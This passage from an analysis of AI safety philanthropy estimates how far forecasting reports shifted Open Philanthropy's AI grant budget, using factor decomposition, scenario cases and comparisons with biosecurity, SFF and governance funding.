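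These payments cover all causes, so neither number is an estimate for AI. But switching from a straight line to a constant growth rate reverses the sign of the result.

### Four factors in one funder's budget

Another approach is to ask what a report could have changed inside Open Philanthropy. Its AI budget in any year is

*B* = *A* × *s* × *a* × *g*

*A* is the donors' available assets, *s* is the share of those assets that Open Philanthropy plans to spend in a year, *a* is AI's share of the planned spending, and *g* is the fraction of the planned AI budget that Open Philanthropy actually grants. A report could raise *s* by shortening the period over which the assets are to be spent, *a* by making AI seem more important, and *g* by leading to more hiring. It would have little influence on *A* unless it changed how the donors invested.

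| Factor | 2021 | 2023 | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, *A* | $20B | $10B | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Planned spending rate, *s* | 8% | 8% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Planned share for AI, *a* | 13.5% | 18% | 1.33 | +0.29 |
| Fraction granted, *g* | 25% | 50% | 2.00 | +0.69 |
| AI budget, *B* | $54M | $72M | 1.33 | +0.29 |

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the last column shows how much each factor contributed. The fall in assets and the rise in the fraction granted cancel out.

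Some of these values rest on published statements and some on inference:

- The assets follow from Karnofsky's remarks about sustainable spending, which imply about $3.9 billion for longtermist work in early 2023. If that was 40% of the total, the total was about $10 billion, and it had roughly halved during 2022.
- The 8% rate corresponds to a 20-year horizon. It is also the lower end of the range that Open Philanthropy's model suggested in 2022.
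- The longtermist portfolio historically received 30% of the money, and for 2023 staff planned on 30% to 50%, so the table uses 40%. It assumes that AI took 45% of the portfolio in both years, as it roughly did in 2022.
- Karnofsky said longtermist spending could about double before reaching the 20-year rate, which makes *g* about 50% in 2023. The 25% for 2021 is whatever makes portfolio spending come to $120 million, or 30% of that year's $400 million.

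The 2021 result is plausible. About 12% of Open Philanthropy's total giving up to 2023 went to AI safety, narrowly defined, and 12% of $400 million is $48 million. The 2023 result is less certain, because the narrower count for that year was only $46 million.

The split between *s* and *g* is partly arbitrary, because carrying out half of an 8% plan produces the same grants as carrying out all of a 4% plan. The estimate of *g* also depends on the date of the asset figure. By October 2023 the assets had recovered to about two thirds of their peak. With that figure, *g* rose only from 25% to about 38%, which leaves less growth that hiring could explain.

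### A low, a central and a high case

Each case assumes that the reports caused some part of these changes, then subtracts that part to estimate what Open Philanthropy would have granted without the reports.

| Part caused by the reports | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned spending rate | None | None | Raised from 5.5% to 8% (+0.37) |
| Planned share for AI | None | One sixth of the rise (+0.05) | All of the rise (+0.29) |
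| Fraction granted | None | One tenth of the rise (+0.07) | Half of the rise (+0.35) |
| Sum of logarithms | 0 | +0.12 | +1.01 |
| 2023 AI budget without the reports | $72M | $64M | $26M |
| Effect of the reports in 2023 | $0 | $8M | $46M |

The low case accepts Karnofsky's statement that AI was already a priority in 2016, and assumes that the FTX collapse and the AI boom explain the rest of the change in funding. The effect could be even lower, because it would be negative if the early reports reduced funding, as Yudkowsky suspected.

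In the central case, the one sixth comes from Moskovitz's comment. Weighting his three reasons equally and splitting the one about timelines evenly between the reports and visible AI progress gives the reports one sixth. The one tenth for the fraction granted is a guess, and it is low because much of the increase probably came from new organizations that could use money and from plans made in 2021, when the donors were getting richer.

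The high case fits the evidence poorly. It assumes that Open Philanthropy would have planned for 50 years instead of 20 if nobody had written the reports, although Karnofsky did not give the reports as a reason when he explained the horizon. It also assumes that a lower ceiling would have cut grants in proportion, although Open Philanthropy was spending only half of what the ceiling allowed. Without the horizon assumption, the effect falls from $46 million to about $34 million.

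Open Philanthropy's total giving in 2023 also counts against the high case. Longterm Wiki's summary of the organization's review of that year puts the total at over $750 million. If the longtermist portfolio stayed near $157 million a year, it received only about a fifth of the total, below its historical share of 30%. Grants missing from the database would raise that fraction, but it is hard to argue that the reports had already shifted much money toward AI by then.

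All three cases stop at 2023. If the central ratio still applied in 2026, the reports would account for about $110 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety. The true figure could be smaller, because anyone can now see much of what the forecasts predicted, so the reports should have less effect on what donors believe. It could also be larger, since an organization that got its first grant a year early because of a report may have been ready for a much bigger one by 2026.

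### September 2020 to February 2022

Neither FTX nor ChatGPT could have affected the totals between Carlsmith's report and the opening of the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending seems to have picked up before the Future Fund opened. A reader's count of its public database found $235 million in longtermist grants from July 2021 to the end of 2022. Grants for AI, longtermist community building and biosecurity in 2022 account for at least $158 million of that, which leaves at most $77 million for the second half of 2021, close to the pace of 2022.

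Rising donor assets make the comparison unreliable. Open Philanthropy was already planning to double its giving across all causes, so AI would probably have received more money even if no one had written a forecast.

The forecasts from those months were also the least urgent of the series, so even an unconfounded result for this window would be weak evidence about the effects of Cotra's 2022 update or Davidson's takeoff draft.

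### AI against biosecurity

Biosecurity grants come from the same donors, went through the same pause and lost the same rival funder, FTX, but ChatGPT had no obvious bearing on them. Comparing AI with biosecurity therefore removes much of the effect of assets and FTX. The remaining difference includes the effects of everything specific to AI, such as the reports, ChatGPT and AI progress, so the comparison can at best set an upper limit on the effect of the reports.

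| Period and funder | AI | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, effective altruist donors | $40M | $41M | 1.0 |
| 2022 to June, Future Fund | $20M | $30M | 0.7 |
| 2022, Open Philanthropy | $72M | about $29M | 2.5 |
| September 2023 to April 2024, Good Ventures | $31.7M | $6.5M | 4.9 |
| 2025, SFF | 86% of its round | 7% of its round | 12 |
| 2026, Coefficient Giving | over $1B expected | over $150M by September | roughly 7 |

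The Future Fund's biosecurity figure comes from a comment under the 2022 edition of *Historical EA funding data*. The same comment gives $14.4 million for Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants by late August 2022. The spreadsheet's compiler thought the published list was complete only to about June. In earlier years about 49% of grants were dated by that point in the year, which gives roughly $29 million for all of 2022. The 2023 and 2024 figures are sums of the individual grants Good Ventures lists under each label. The SFF percentages come from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

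AI and biosecurity received about equal amounts in 2019. By early 2024 AI was getting almost five times as much. On a log scale, more than half of that change had happened by the end of 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The reports may have contributed to this early change, but so may GPT-3 and the other AI progress of those years. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, similarly found that over roughly five years Open Philanthropy's AI grants had grown while its other catastrophic risk grants had stayed about level. One reader doubted this because several well-known organizations outside AI had shrunk.

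The apparent doubling of the ratio between 2022 and early 2024 depends on very few grants. The $10.5 million that RAND received in October 2023 is a third of the AI total for those eight months, and without it the ratio is 3.2 instead of 4.9. Two research grants make up 90% of the biosecurity total.

Grant labels can also make AI funding look smaller than it was. Open Philanthropy's downloadable database kept only one label per grant, and one AI grant of more than $13 million appeared only under "Longtermism." Open Philanthropy therefore appeared to have made a single AI grant of $1.8 million, and the commenter in 2022 concluded that the Future Fund had given ten times as much to AI. Good Ventures' list also puts $3.4 million for the MATS research training program in November 2023 under global catastrophic risks, so the AI figure in the table is too low.

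Biosecurity is also a doubtful control for other reasons. The Covid-19 pandemic changed the field in 2020 and 2021, just as the first reports came out. The Future Fund had given more to biosecurity than to AI, so biosecurity lost more funding when the fund collapsed. Both areas draw on one budget, so if staff move $10 million from biosecurity to AI because of a forecast, the gap between the two grows by $20 million, twice the true effect on AI.

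### Open Philanthropy against the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn, who funds most of SFF's grants, saw the same AI progress and public reaction as Open Philanthropy but did not share its staff or assets. But his wealth had a different kind of shock.

| Year | SFF, all causes | SFF, AI safety | Tallinn's total giving | Pledged minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | — | — | $22M | $14.4M |
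| 2022 | — | about $7M | — | — |
| 2023 | $33M | about $30M | $44M | $23.8M |
| 2024 | $41M | about $30M (see below) | $51M | $42M |
| 2025 | $35M | about $29M | — | pledge ended |
| 2026 | $64M, including $29M from Moskovitz | — | — | — |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $30 million for AI in 2024, level with 2023. The narrower count of $13.2 million for AI safety looks like a steep fall only because it covers just the main round, worth $19.9 million. SFF's own list adds $16.6 million from a separate committee and $4.1 million from a round on hardware that could limit how people use AI chips, and most of this additional money was also for AI. The three parts come to about $41 million, matching the total in the table.

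SFF's AI grants jumped in 2023, while Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk spending was flat. SFF's grants then leveled off, while Coefficient Giving's AI commitments grew about sixfold. Subtracting SFF's change from Open Philanthropy's therefore gives a negative effect for 2022 to 2023 and a very large positive one for 2024 to 2026. If both funders were responding to the same news about AI, they responded in different years.

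The price of ether may explain much of the growth in Jaan Tallinn's giving. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) committed him in advance to a minimum level of giving for 2020 to 2024 that follows the ether price. He gave $22 million in 2021 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, 2022) and $44 million in 2023 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, 2024). Between 2021 and 2024 his giving rose by $29 million, while the pledged minimum rose by almost $28 million. The amount he gave above the minimum was largest in 2023, at about $20 million, which is consistent with a response to the events of that spring.

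Tallinn could also read the reports. The comparison misses any effect they had on him, so it can detect only what Open Philanthropy gained from employing the people who wrote them. By 2026 the two funders were no longer separate, because SFF's total included $29 million from Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Without that, SFF's total was about $35 million, the same as the year before. SFF lists him as the source of about $3 million for Lightcone, which by Habryka's account could no longer get grants from Open Philanthropy. A database would show Moskovitz's money as growth at the comparison fund.

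### Technical against governance grants

Two programs inside Open Philanthropy had the same donors, assets, funding bar and access to every draft of the reports, but differed in their exposure to politics. If ChatGPT mainly made policymakers in Washington and London more receptive, governance grants should have grown first. A forecast that time is short would be a reason to increase grants in both programs.

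Governance funding grew first. In autumn 2023 the governance team aimed to move over $100 million a year, while the technical team had recommended about $25 million in ten months. By 2025 the technical team had caught up. This order is consistent with public attention having increased governance funding in 2023. The technical team's new call for proposals and faster approvals explain its later surge more directly than reports published two or more years earlier.

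The governance team had five people and the technical team had one for most of 2023, so the same surge of interest would have produced more governance grants than technical ones, even without the reports. Yearly totals would also miss any influence Cotra's forecasts had on which technical projects she chose.

Some grants are hard to classify as technical or governance work. Good Ventures lists $20.8 million under AI risk for September to December 2023. Half of that is a grant to RAND that clearly concerns policy. Another $6 million went to OpenMined for software that lets outsiders audit AI systems. Governance makes up 52% of the total if the OpenMined grant counts as technical work and 80% if it counts as governance.

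### Too few funders and too few years

There are eight yearly totals from 2019 to 2026. A model of them needs a starting level, a trend, and one effect each for the reports, the FTX collapse, the donors' assets, ChatGPT, other AI progress and hiring. With eight unknowns and eight data points, the model can fit any set of totals perfectly.

Dropping hiring from the model would leave one residual degree of freedom. The 95% confidence interval would then extend almost 13 standard errors to either side of the estimate, compared with about two in a large sample. Monthly totals would add rows to the data without adding events, because FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release each happened only once.

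Data on more funders would help if the funders were independent. An analyst could check whether Open Philanthropy's giving rose unusually fast by counting how many funders without in-house forecasters increased their giving as quickly. But with four main funders, Open Philanthropy's giving would rise fastest by chance one time in four, so the test could never give strong evidence. It would be weaker still in practice, because one of the four closed in 2022 and the other three share money.

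In the central case, the reports account for $8 million of the 2023 budget, which is less than the single $10.5 million grant to RAND. If the foundation had recorded that grant in January 2024 instead of October 2023, the 2023 total would have fallen by more than the reports' estimated effect.
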